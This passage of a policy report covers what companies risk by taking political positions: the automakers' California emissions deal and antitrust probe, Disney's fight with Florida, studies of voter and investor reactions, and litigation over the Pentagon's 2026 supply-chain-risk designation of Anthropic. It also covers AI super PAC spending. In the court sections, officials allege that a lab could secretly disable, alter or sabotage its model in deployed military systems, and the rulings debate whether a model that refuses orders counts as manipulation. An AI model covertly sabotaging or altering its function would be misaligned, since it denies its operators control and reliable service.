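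Investors reacted favorably on average. They apparently treated secret access to governors as something worth having, and worried less about the embarrassment.

Donors to one party's governors had made no public promise that the donations contradicted, so the study can't show what happens to a company whose reputation depends on asking for strict rules. It does suggest that shareholders won't do much to close the gap between a company's public and private positions. In the cases above, the pressure came from allies, journalists and legislators.

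Little other research exists on the question. NMSRC's *Corporate Political Activity & Political Connections*, a reading list that scholars of nonmarket strategy contribute to, has 46 published works. Only three have titles about covert or concealed activity, and Werner wrote or co-wrote all three. One of them, written with Minefee and McDonnell, is a 2021 replication and extension of his own study.

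*Theoretical Light in Empirical Darkness* (Jia, Markus and Werner, 2023) is a theory paper with no data of its own. It analyzes concealment as a strategy, in which companies choose which political activity to hide and from whom. If they do, studies based on disclosed lobbying and donations cover only a selected part of companies' political activity, probably the least embarrassing part.

The same problem affects the four cases here, in the other direction. They came to light through a leak, a request for documents, a sting and a carelessly handled file, and reporters covered them because the private position looked worse than the public one. Reporters rarely write about a lab whose private drafts match its speeches, so we can't use these four cases to estimate how common the gap is, among labs or anyone else.

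American law makes it hard to find out whether a company's private lobbying falls short of its public advocacy. Companies that lobby Congress must report how much they spend and which bills and issues they lobby on, but not which side they took or what text they proposed. Congress is also exempt from the Freedom of Information Act. TIME could get OpenAI's paper by requesting it from the European Commission, but Anthropic's draft could become public only if someone with a copy shared it.

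## Do companies pay a price for taking political positions?

In July 2019 Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen backed a state's strict rules for their own products while the federal government was trying to weaken those rules. Anthropic did something similar when it endorsed SB 53. Within weeks of the carmakers' move, the US Justice Department was investigating them.

California sets its own limits on car emissions, with federal permission, and at the time 13 other states followed them. The first Trump administration planned to freeze the national limits at their 2020 level and end California's right to set stricter ones. The four companies agreed instead to cut greenhouse gas emissions from the cars they sold anywhere in the country by 3.7% a year for five years, according to the California Air Resources Board's *California and major automakers reach groundbreaking framework agreement on clean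 emission standards*. The existing Obama-era standards required the same total cut in four years, at 4.7% a year.

The companies accepted much stricter rules than the federal government wanted, though slightly looser ones than existing law required. They agreed not to challenge California's rules, and they got a single standard to plan around and extra credit for selling electric cars.

### The antitrust investigation

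The Justice Department suspected the companies of agreeing with one another, and not just with California, to limit the cars they would sell. Competitors may not normally do that, even for a good cause. The companies had two likely defenses, because antitrust law generally exempts both conduct that carries out a state's policy and joint lobbying.

The timing suggested retaliation. On August 21 President Trump complained on Twitter that car executives "don't want to fight California regulators", and the department's Antitrust Division opened its investigation the next day. In *Testimony of John W. Elias*, Elias (2020), a career prosecutor there, testified to the House Judiciary Committee that the division's political leaders told staff to open the case that same day. He said that policy staff, who didn't normally run such investigations, wrote the paperwork. The enforcement lawyers who then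 received the case doubted its basis and asked for more time, but the division went ahead.

The U.S. Department of Justice (2020) told Senator Sheldon Whitehouse that it had begun evaluating the deal in early August, before the tweets. It also said it had good reason to suspect a pact among competitors, because the four companies had signed one announcement containing the words "we all agree".

The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General later reviewed thousands of documents and interviewed several of the officials involved. Its *Preliminary Review of Allegations Concerning the Antitrust Division's Handling of the Automakers* (2024) mostly supports the department's chronology. Officials discussed the deal at a meeting on July 30, and career lawyers finished a draft memo on August 6 that called it potentially unlawful. Makan Delrahim, who ran the division, returned from several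 weeks of travel on the afternoon of the tweets, which may explain why he suddenly wanted the paperwork on August 22. The lawyer who had less than two hours to turn the draft into a formal memo found the rush suspicious in hindsight but stood by his legal analysis. The Inspector General found no contact between the White House and the division about the automakers and concluded that there was too little evidence of improper political influence to justify a fuller inquiry, although the timing "gave us pause."

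The same records show that other officials in the department did want to use antitrust law against California's allies. According to notes from August 2, the deputy attorney general asked the environment division, which represented the agencies behind the rollback, whether it could "allege autos are making agreements in restraint of trade". Two weeks later a senior lawyer in that division emailed antitrust officials, urging them to consider subpoenas and complaining that some people wanted to "stick a finger in the eye of the President". An antitrust official raised an objection with the deputy attorney general's office that day. The lawyer declined to be interviewed by the Inspector General, who can't compel former employees to testify.

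The Antitrust Division probably had a legal question worth investigating, and officials around it probably welcomed the investigation for political reasons. One part of Elias's testimony is harder to explain innocently. By November 8, each company had sworn that it had dealt with California separately, which removed the basis for the case. Elias said political leaders then told staff to look into California's plan to buy state vehicles only from automakers that met the stricter limits. The Inspector General did not discuss this instruction.

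The division closed the case in January 2020 without taking action. Each automaker had to answer only one formal question, so the direct burden was small. Investigations can do much more harm. Elias testified that the division also investigated ten cannabis mergers because Attorney General William Barr disliked the industry. In one, the companies handed over 1.3 million documents, and the merger collapsed even though the division never brought a case.

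Volvo later joined the California deal. According to the California Air Resources Board's *Framework Agreements on Clean Cars*, the state ultimately made a separate agreement with each company. This made it harder to describe the deal as a pact among competitors.

### The automakers that sided with Washington

In October 2019 General Motors, Fiat Chrysler, Toyota and ten smaller automakers sided with the federal government in a lawsuit over California's authority, Krisher and Knickmeyer reported for the Associated Press. They were rewarded with lighter federal standards in March 2020. Shepardson's *Defying Trump, California locks in vehicle emission deals with major automakers* reports that these required cars to become 1.5% more efficient each year, compared with about 3.7% under California's deal with other automakers. DieselNet's *California finalizes fuel efficiency agreements with five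 automakers* (2020) gives the federal target as an average of 40 miles per gallon by 2026. The Obama rule had set 55 by 2025.

California then stopped buying cars from GM, Fiat Chrysler and Toyota. Autoblog (2019) reported that between 2016 and 2018 the state had bought $58.6 million of vehicles from GM, $55.8 million from Fiat Chrysler and $10.6 million from Toyota. For GM that came to about $20 million a year, out of annual revenue of well over $100 billion.

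Under the California Department of General Services' *Vehicle Manufacturer Purchasing Restrictions*, state agencies may buy only from companies that have committed to cutting their fleets' emissions and that recognize California's authority to set standards. The emissions requirement is ordinary environmental policy, but requiring a company to accept the state's side of a legal dispute comes closer to retaliation. Yet when the Justice Department dropped its investigation, Governor Newsom condemned the president's "weaponization of federal agencies", according to The Japan Times (2020).

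The advantage of siding with the Trump administration lasted about as long as the administration did. GM withdrew from the litigation in November 2020, a few weeks after Trump lost the election (JURIST, *GM withdraws support from Trump administration litigation on California auto emissions*, 2020). Toyota, Fiat Chrysler and others followed in February 2021, calling it "a gesture of good faith" (DispatchLIVE, *Toyota, Fiat Chrysler drop support for Trump effort to bar California emissions*, 2021). The Biden administration then set stricter limits, starting with 2023 models. In January 2022 GM recognized California's authority, which made it eligible to sell to the state again (Skibell, *About-face*, 2022).

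Neither group of automakers suffered much, but truck makers who signed a similar deal later had to abandon it. In 2023 the four companies with about 99% of the US heavy-duty truck market signed the Clean Truck Partnership with California. They promised to meet the state's truck rules even if a court found that California had no power to impose them. In June 2025 President Trump signed resolutions that canceled the federal permission behind those rules.

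The Federal Trade Commission (2025) closed its investigation of the partnership that August after the companies promised in writing to treat the deal as unenforceable. They also promised never to sign another state agreement that fixes output or emissions and lets competitors enforce it, or one that would last longer than the state's authority. The commission didn't find that anyone had broken the law, and the companies wrote that they had believed the deal was legal, according to FreightWaves' *Clean Truck Partnership takes another blow with FTC deal*. The commission had a serious competition argument, since almost the whole market had signed the same agreement. It also praised the outcome as protection from "regulatory overreach by the State of California".

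A lab that endorses a bill is lobbying, so it has a stronger defense than the truck makers. If several labs jointly promised a state that they would hold back certain models, their position would be more like the truck makers'.

### Threats, agencies and laws

Protect Democracy's *Punishing Corporate Expression* (2023) sorts the many ways officials can hurt a company that takes a position into rhetorical threats, administrative tools and legislative power. The nonprofit, which opposes authoritarian politics, wants companies to consider several questions before they call an action an abuse, including whether it serves a real policy purpose, whether the official has the power to carry it out, whether it singles out one company, and whether it fits a pattern of silencing critics.

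Politicians in both parties have threatened companies for speaking out. In March 2021 Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, argued with Amazon on Twitter about its taxes. She wrote that she would fight to break up large technology companies so that Amazon would no longer be "powerful enough to heckle senators with snotty tweets". After Coca-Cola, Delta and other companies criticized a Georgia voting law that year, Mitch McConnell, the Senate's Republican leader, warned that corporations would face "serious consequences" if they took sides. Neither senator could have carried out the threat alone. Warren had already campaigned for breaking up technology companies in 2019, so Amazon's tweets didn't cause her position, though she presented a breakup as punishment for them.

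Governors can act on their own. In March 2023, Governor Gavin Newsom announced that California would not renew a contract with Walgreens because the company had decided not to sell the abortion pill mifepristone in some states. He later backed away from the threat. Walgreens said it was managing legal risk, not making a political statement.

Legislatures can also penalize companies for taking political positions. In 2018, after a school shooting, Delta ended a discount for National Rifle Association members, and Georgia's legislature then dropped a proposed jet fuel tax exemption that would have benefited the airline.

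Disney's dispute with Florida shows why a law is an effective tool for punishing a company that takes a political position. In March 2022 Governor Ron DeSantis signed a law restricting classroom teaching about sexual orientation and gender identity. Disney said the same day that it wanted the law repealed or struck down. For five decades, the company had received tax and other benefits from a special district that governed the land around Walt Disney World. DeSantis soon signed a bill to dissolve the district, and in 2023 the legislature replaced it with one whose board he appointed.

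Disney sued, arguing that the state had punished it for its speech. A federal judge, Allen Winsor, dismissed the case in January 2024. According to JURIST's *Disney lawsuit against Florida Governor Ron DeSantis dismissed* (2024), he ruled that Disney couldn't sue the governor because it hadn't shown that his future appointments would harm it. Disney may have been able to sue the new district, but it lost there too, because a company can't challenge a law that is constitutional on its face by arguing that legislators passed it for a bad reason. WOGX's *Federal judge dismisses Disney lawsuit against DeSantis* (2024) reported that the law about the district's board neither restricted speech nor named Disney.

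Under that rule, even strong evidence of a governor's motive may not help a company if the legislature passes a carefully drafted law. Agencies and individual officials have less protection. In May 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously allowed the National Rifle Association to proceed with a lawsuit claiming that a New York regulator had pressured insurers to drop it because of its views. The Pentagon's 2026 action against Anthropic was also administrative, so the company could argue about motive in court.

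It's difficult to say what the dispute cost Disney. WHYY's *A federal judge dismisses Disney's lawsuit against Florida Gov. Ron DeSantis* notes that the company canceled plans for a $1 billion campus in Florida, but Disney gave changing business conditions as a reason. Disney settled with the new district in March 2024. It had lost its influence over the district, but that June the district's board approved an agreement that allowed the company to invest up to $17 billion in its resort over the following decade or two.

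### What voters think of retaliation

Myers, Wander and McGrath (2024), in *Electoral Costs of Political Retaliation*, tested whether voters punish politicians who retaliate against businesses that criticize their policies. They recruited 528 Americans in February 2024 and another 490 that April to repeat the experiment. Each participant read a short news story about a governor who was about to sign a bill that the state's largest business had criticized. The governor was randomly assigned to the participant's party or a different one. In one version, the governor stood by the bill. In another, the governor also criticized the business publicly. In the third, the governor criticized the business, removed its tax benefits, urged a boycott and proposed a law to block its future opportunities.

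Participants then rated how likely they were to vote to re-elect the governor, from −10 to +10, and how much they supported the governor's response to the business, on a scale of the same length. Retaliation lowered willingness to vote for the governor by 3.1 points and support for the response by 5.0. Public criticism alone changed neither. Governors from the participant's own party scored 6.8 points higher on the voting question and 5.0 higher on support for the response, so retaliation reduced support for the response as much as being from a different party did.

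The researchers had expected voters to excuse their own side, and Republicans to excuse it more than Democrats, but neither happened:

| Voter and governor | Willingness to vote without retaliation | Change after retaliation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Democrat, Democratic governor | 3.4 | −4.8 |
| Republican, Republican governor | 1.9 | −3.1 |
| Democrat, Republican governor | −4.5 | −2.0 |
| Republican, Democratic governor | −5.1 | −2.4 |

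The average drop was larger for a governor of the voter's own party, at 4.1 points compared with 2.2, but Myers and colleagues treat this difference as only suggestive because it was not clear in the first round of the experiment.

These results probably overstate how much retribution would hurt a real official. The story made it clear that the governor wanted to hurt the company's profits, whereas real officials nearly always give another reason, such as antitrust law or a company's unfair privileges. The story also named no company or issue, and participants answered right after reading it. In Northwestern University's *Political retribution doesn't pay*, McGrath said that "we can't say how big or small the effect is" in the real world.

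One reason politicians might retaliate against companies for taking political positions is that many may expect voters to like it. Majorities in both parties say business should be less involved in political advocacy, and only a little over a third of Americans want companies to take public positions on current events. An official could easily mistake these views for support for punishing companies that speak.

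Another possible reason is that voters still prefer their own party's governor after the governor retaliates. In the experiment, they rated their willingness to vote for that governor between −1 and −2 on average, compared with −4.5 or −5.1 for a governor from the other party who had done nothing. A general election mostly offers those two choices, so many unhappy supporters would presumably vote for the governor anyway or stay home. DeSantis won re-election by 19 points in November 2022, about seven months after he signed the bill to dissolve Disney's district. The dispute clearly didn't prevent his re-election, though many things affected the result.

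Retaliation can also influence people other than voters. Other companies see it and may keep quiet, which can matter more to an official than harming the original target. Appointed officials don't face voters.

### Boycotts, donations and share prices

Activists can also make it harder for a company to take part in politics. In *Blacklisted Benefactors*, Mary-Hunter McDonnell and Timothy Werner tracked campaign contributions from the political action committees of companies that social movements had boycotted. After a boycott, the committees gave significantly less, and politicians refunded a larger share of their contributions.

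The refunds are more interesting than the drop in giving because they are the politicians' decision. A company may give less simply to avoid attention, but a refund suggests that a politician doesn't want to be connected with a company in trouble. A lab could lose access to legislators in the same way if enough people came to see it as toxic. But most boycotts are about a company's own conduct, such as how it treats workers or animals, rather than the laws it supports. The study also doesn't cover super PACs, since they don't give money to candidates and there is nothing to refund.

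Investors tend to dislike political stands. In *Corporate Sociopolitical Activism and Firm Value* (2020), Yashoda Bhagwat and three colleagues ran an event study of 293 occasions on which 149 companies in 39 industries publicly took a side on a partisan issue. Share prices fell on average, and fell further when the position clashed with the values of a company's customers, employees or state legislators. Bhagwat and colleagues think investors saw activism as a sign that a company was putting resources into something risky with an uncertain return.

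The study covers positions on divisive questions that usually have little to do with a company's products, so its average is a poor guide to AI labs. A lab that supports a safety law takes a position on its own business, and its customers may well agree, since most Americans want such rules. Investors can also see a direct benefit in some rules, as they did for some of the manufacturers in Kennard's study. Anthropic and OpenAI were privately held while they did most of their advocacy, so researchers can't run the same test on them.

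Disney, Delta and most of the other well-known targets got into trouble over social issues such as guns, voting or what schools teach. The automakers are the best match for the labs, because they accepted regulation of their own products. But they had not warned the public that those products might cause a catastrophe, so the Justice Department had to rely on antitrust law against them. When a lab warns that its models are dangerous, officials who want to act against it can cite that warning.

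## Has the US government punished Anthropic for its safety advocacy?

On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. About an hour later, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, announced that the department would designate the company a supply-chain risk. This designation is a finding that a supplier threatens national security, and it bars the supplier from some or all government work. No other American company had received it as of September 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

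Two courts have since disagreed about the reason. A judge in California found that officials were punishing Anthropic for criticizing them in public, while an appeals court in Washington found that they were reacting to a contract term Anthropic wouldn't accept. The speech at issue was mostly about how the military may use AI, which overlaps only partly with Anthropic's campaign for laws that would regulate AI labs. So even if the California judge is right, the government may not have been punishing Anthropic for its lobbying.

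### The contract dispute

Anthropic had been a favored supplier. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history, most of which neither side disputes. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Throughout, Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could kill without a human decision.

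In fall 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on autonomous killing and domestic surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing and that surveillance law predated what AI can do with information about Americans. He offered more than once to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. In January 2026 Hegseth told the department to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI.

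By then both sides were also arguing in public. Amodei published a long essay in January calling for limits on AI in surveillance and weapons, and discussed the subject with the New York Times on February 12. On February 24 Hegseth met him, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave him three days to accept. If he refused, the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or it might use the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to supply the government, to obtain Claude without the restrictions.

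Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26. The next day Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help with the transition. Hegseth accused it of "arrogance and betrayal" and said no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief that there are two cases because he made the formal determinations, on March 3, under two different laws. Anthropic filed both cases on March 9, one in San Francisco and the other in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington where the newer law sends challenges.

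### The California rulings

Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures on March 26 with a preliminary injunction, which lasts while the case continues. She wrote that the ban appeared "designed to punish" Anthropic (Tillman, 2026, *DOJ to Appeal Court Order Halting Trump's Ban on Anthropic AI*). If the Pentagon had real security concerns, it "could just stop using Claude", according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which covers California. That court paused the appeal at the government's request until the Washington case was over.

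On August 27, Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost all its claims. Under the test she applied, Anthropic had to show that its speech was a substantial motive for the government's actions. The government then had to show that it would have done the same without that motive.

For the first part, Lin relied on what officials had written. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, also wrote the four-page memo justifying the designation. In it he said that Anthropic's risk level had escalated, partly because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press." Lin also thought there was little reason to announce the penalty on social media before anyone had made the required findings, except to make a public example of a critic.

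The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin was not persuaded. The two restrictions had been in the Pentagon's terms for two years without anyone raising a security concern. The measures also reached far beyond the contract, to agencies with no national security role and private deals with no military connection. On March 4, the day after the formal determination, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here." From April, officials were discussing how to use Anthropic's Mythos model in sensitive work, and Lin found it hard to believe that they really feared sabotage.

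The memo's main technical claim also failed. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government didn't rebut, that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the Pentagon tests each new version before installing it. The government then argued that Anthropic might hide something in a future version. Pentagon rules assign such risk assessments to the under secretary for intelligence, not to the official negotiating the contract.

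Lin is less convincing when she reads a government filing as an admission that Anthropic could not have escaped the penalties by accepting the Pentagon's terms on February 27. Hegseth's ultimatum three days earlier strongly implied that it could. The ultimatum also came before Amodei's public refusal, so the refusal can't have prompted it, although his essay and the earlier press coverage could have.

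### The appeals ruling

The D.C. Circuit had already declined, on April 8, to suspend the other designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military purchasing during an armed conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25 it upheld the designation 2–1 in an opinion by Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao.

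The majority agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy and that the exclusion harmed the company. But it found no causal link between the advocacy and the exclusion, mainly because of the order of events, according to passages printed in Reason. Anthropic had campaigned for safety limits since its founding, yet the Pentagon took no action against it in 2024 or 2025 and included it in the $200 million award. The Pentagon kept negotiating after Amodei's January essay and acted only when the talks broke down. The majority gave little weight to the insults in Hegseth's post because the post also complained at length about Anthropic's refusal to give the Pentagon full access.

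Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a news blog's account of the opinion, quotes the majority as writing that the Pentagon acted on the refusal, "not based on the company's support for greater governmental regulation of AI technology."

The 2018 law behind this designation covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority held that this requires no bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it," and Anthropic shapes what Claude will refuse to do by training every new version. Hegseth had claimed urgency and skipped the advance notice that the law normally requires. The majority called any error harmless because Anthropic responded afterwards and, on June 3, Hegseth still refused to reconsider.

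Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented based on her reading of the law, without addressing the free speech question. She read "manipulate" as covering only deliberate and deceptive subversion because the law lists it with "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". In her view, Congress did not mean the law to cover a contractor that openly enforces limits the government dislikes. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation.

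### Why both rulings can stand

| | California, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Law behind the designation | A 2010 law on military purchasing | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can be a risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product |
| Measures under review | One designation, Trump's ban across the government, and Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic | The other designation only |
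| Role of speech | A substantial motive, without which the government would not have acted as it did | No causal link |
| Result | All three measures blocked or set aside | Claude stays out of the Pentagon's supply chain |

The two rulings do not contradict each other, because they apply different laws. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower 2010 definition. Anthropic can be a supplier whose product might refuse an order without being a hostile saboteur.

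The two courts contradict each other about motive, though they drew on many of the same events. Neither can overrule the other, because Lin's rulings are appealed to the Ninth Circuit and Congress gave cases under the 2018 law to the D.C. Circuit alone. The courts may differ partly because they had to explain different government actions. A government that only wanted its contract term might well exclude Claude from military systems, but it is much harder to see why it would also stop the Treasury from using Claude or forbid a defense contractor to buy it for unrelated work.

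Both courts also assumed that refusing a contract term and speaking about it are separate acts. Guariglia (2026), in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, notes that Lin left open whether a company's choices about how people may use its technology are themselves protected speech. Guariglia works for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that supported Anthropic in court. If a higher court decided that such choices are protected speech, the D.C. Circuit's distinction would be hard to maintain.

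On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the Pentagon "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and leaves an American company with less procedural protection than an alleged foreign terrorist organization. It also argues that Hegseth justified skipping notice with a single sentence about urgency, and that the majority overlooked officials' own statements about why they acted.

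Kevin Frazier (2026) made a related criticism of the ruling in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, published in Lawfare, which covers national security law. He says the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its reading, while Congress's own words describe a different kind of threat. The petition was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take it. He wrote that the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that sided with the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

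### The June export-control order

On June 12, while both cases were in progress, the Commerce Department issued an export-control order that made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1. OpenAI, by contrast, limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

The gentler treatment of OpenAI, which had asked for lighter regulation, was not necessarily a reward, because the two companies were in different positions. Anthropic's models were already available, so officials who were worried about them could no longer ask for a delay. It would matter a great deal whether they asked Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily before ordering it to. OpenAI had also spoken publicly about regulation, publishing its proposal for a national law ten days before the order.

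The order lasted less than three weeks and a competitor faced a version of the same restriction, which makes retaliation less likely. Anthropic's own report on Mythos had also given officials a security reason for the order. The order came two days after Reuters reported on Anthropic's opposition to preemption, but Anthropic was lobbying constantly that summer, so the timing is weak evidence of retaliation.

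Judges could compare the Pentagon's official reasons for its actions with emails, a memo and sworn declarations. No similar record seems to be public for the June order, so suspicion of it rests mainly on how the same administration behaved in February.

### Did lobbying for regulation play a part?

Some officials resented the lobbying, as David Sacks's attack on Anthropic four months before the ban showed. Amodei believed the lobbying and the ban were connected. In a February 27 memo to employees, which The Information later published, he wrote that the Pentagon disfavored Anthropic because it had not supported Trump, had supported AI regulation and had kept its red lines. He was an interested party writing on the day of the ban, without access to the officials' discussions.

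The evidence that the contract dispute explains the action without the lobbying is stronger:

- The Pentagon gave Anthropic its largest award in July 2025, after the fight over SB 1047 had made the company's views on regulation well known.
- Hegseth's instruction on lawful uses applied to every AI supplier.
- His ultimatum was about the contract term alone and did not ask Anthropic to stop supporting any bill.
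- The posts by Trump and Hegseth on February 27 don't mention AI legislation, and neither do the passages of Michael's memo that Lin quoted.

Michael also made a complaint unrelated to lobbying, that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's part in a military operation abroad. According to media reports that Anthropic gave the court, the contractor was Palantir and the operation was the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that the questioning raised doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the operation, but the questioning could still have sincerely alarmed an official.

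Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a Trump-aligned think tank, gives the best short version of the government's case. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but he objects to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over lawful military uses of it. A military commander could reasonably want to know in advance that a tool won't refuse an order.

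That reasoning justifies changing suppliers, but not trying to cut the supplier off from the rest of the government and from every company that sells to the military. The officials' own words suggest that the penalty was so severe because they were angry at Anthropic's public stand. Resentment of its lobbying may have added to the anger, but neither court discussed any document that shows this.

Comparing Anthropic with other labs doesn't show whether the government punished it for its safety advocacy or for refusing the Pentagon's term. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the ban on Anthropic, but it had also lobbied for lighter rules, so either could explain its better treatment. Hegseth told Amodei that other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns, and apparently no lab refused the term while staying out of the debate about regulation.

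The White House Accord on Super Intelligence also counts against the idea that officials were punishing Anthropic for asking for safety rules. The accord is a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with Trump on September 29, 2026. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI. Anthropic signed four days after the government won in the D.C. Circuit. Reuters reported on December 3 that six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

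The administration invited Anthropic to sign safety commitments, which suggests that it was not determined to punish the company for its views on safety. But the commitments are voluntary, so the invitation doesn't show that officials had come to tolerate Anthropic's campaign for binding laws. The Pentagon also kept its designation of Anthropic in place. Officials negotiated with Anthropic and penalized it in the same week in March, and they could be doing both again.

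### What it cost Anthropic, and who defended it

The Pentagon canceled its contracts with Anthropic and gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude. Within about a week, the State Department, the Treasury and other civilian agencies had ordered an end to its use, and the Department of Energy's nuclear security agency had issued stop-work orders. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about the consequences of dealing with it.

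Anthropic's chief financial officer estimated that the measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by hundreds of millions to billions of dollars, according to Nexstar Media (2026). The company also told Lin that it could lose between half and all of its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related customers. Anthropic made these forecasts while seeking an injunction, which gave it an incentive to emphasize the harm, and they assumed that the measures would stay in force. The broadest measures lasted about five weeks, including the seven days by which Lin delayed her March injunction to let the government appeal.

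The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue and valuation had since risen. Lin gave this little weight, because her injunction had protected the company for most of that time. Still, the direct loss looks small. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, about 0.15% of Anthropic's sales, which by August were running at $65 billion a year.

Hegseth's ban on contractors dealing with Anthropic was a far greater threat. Anthropic's court papers list Google and Amazon Web Services as affiliates, and both sell cloud computing to the military. If the ban had remained in effect and the Pentagon had enforced it literally, the two companies would have had to choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic.

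Anthropic gained unexpected allies. Microsoft backed it, as did dozens of OpenAI and Google employees acting in their personal capacities. In the D.C. Circuit, 149 former judges argued that there is no "national security" exception to ordinary judicial review, according to Gibson Dunn (2026), the law firm that wrote their brief. Civil-liberties supporters ranged from the American Civil Liberties Union to the libertarian Cato Institute. By the petition's count, fifteen outside briefs supported Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, while the docket shows one for the Pentagon, which Thayer filed.

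Some of these allies also had little sympathy for Anthropic's views on regulation. The Chamber of Progress, which had opposed SB 53, joined a free-speech brief for Anthropic. TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which had opposed the bill unless it was amended, filed a joint brief with two other trade groups. They were protecting their own members, who feared that the Pentagon could do the same to them without any findings or process. The CCIA published *Tech Industry Concerned by DC Court Ruling in Pentagon Anthropic Dispute* (2026) on the day of the appeals ruling. In October, it warned in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision widened the range of conduct that counts as a supply-chain risk and left contractors uncertain.

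Conservatives criticized the Pentagon too. In *Anthropic's Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims* (2026), Clay Calvert of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, wrote that Lin's ruling showed the danger of officials making "flimsy allegations" of security threats and attacking companies on social media. Anthropic could not turn this goodwill into votes for its bills, because most of its new allies were defending a supplier's right to refuse the government. Trade associations that defend this right have a reason to oppose a law that lets officials block a model.

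## How have rival companies and investors fought back?

Rival companies and investors can spend money to keep a lab's allies out of Congress. In August 2025 a group of AI investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that backs candidates who favor light regulation. A few months later, advocates of stricter rules set up a competing network, Public First, whose best-known donor is Anthropic. AI super PACs had spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats by the midterm elections of November 2026, according to *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026), which draws on federal filings.

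### The two networks

Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, each gave $25 million to the super PAC Leading the Future, according to *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million in 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). These donors are people connected with OpenAI, not the company itself, a distinction often missing from headlines.

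Leading the Future promises to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or help China take the lead in AI, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). It wants a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. It supports Democrats through an arm called Think Big and Republicans through one called American Mission.

Public First also has an arm for each party. Its super PACs are tied to a nonprofit, Public First Action, which doesn't disclose its donors. Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to the nonprofit on February 12, 2026, and Amodei personally gave Public First $1 million. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the company's money on elections. A Public First spokesman said the money was for educating the public about AI policy, according to a news story on Rep. Lieu's office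 website.

According to the same story, both networks support some guardrails and agree on issues such as protecting children online. But they disagree about preemption. Public First Action opposes federal attempts to freeze state laws without adequate federal safeguards.

It's hard to say how much either side raised. Leading the Future announced in April 2026 that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). In June, Michigan Public put Leading the Future's total at more than $75 million. Public First Action said that month that it had raised $80 million, and a person familiar with the matter said Anthropic had given only its first $20 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). If both statements are right, Anthropic had supplied about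 a quarter of the nonprofit's money.

### Did Anthropic provoke the spending?

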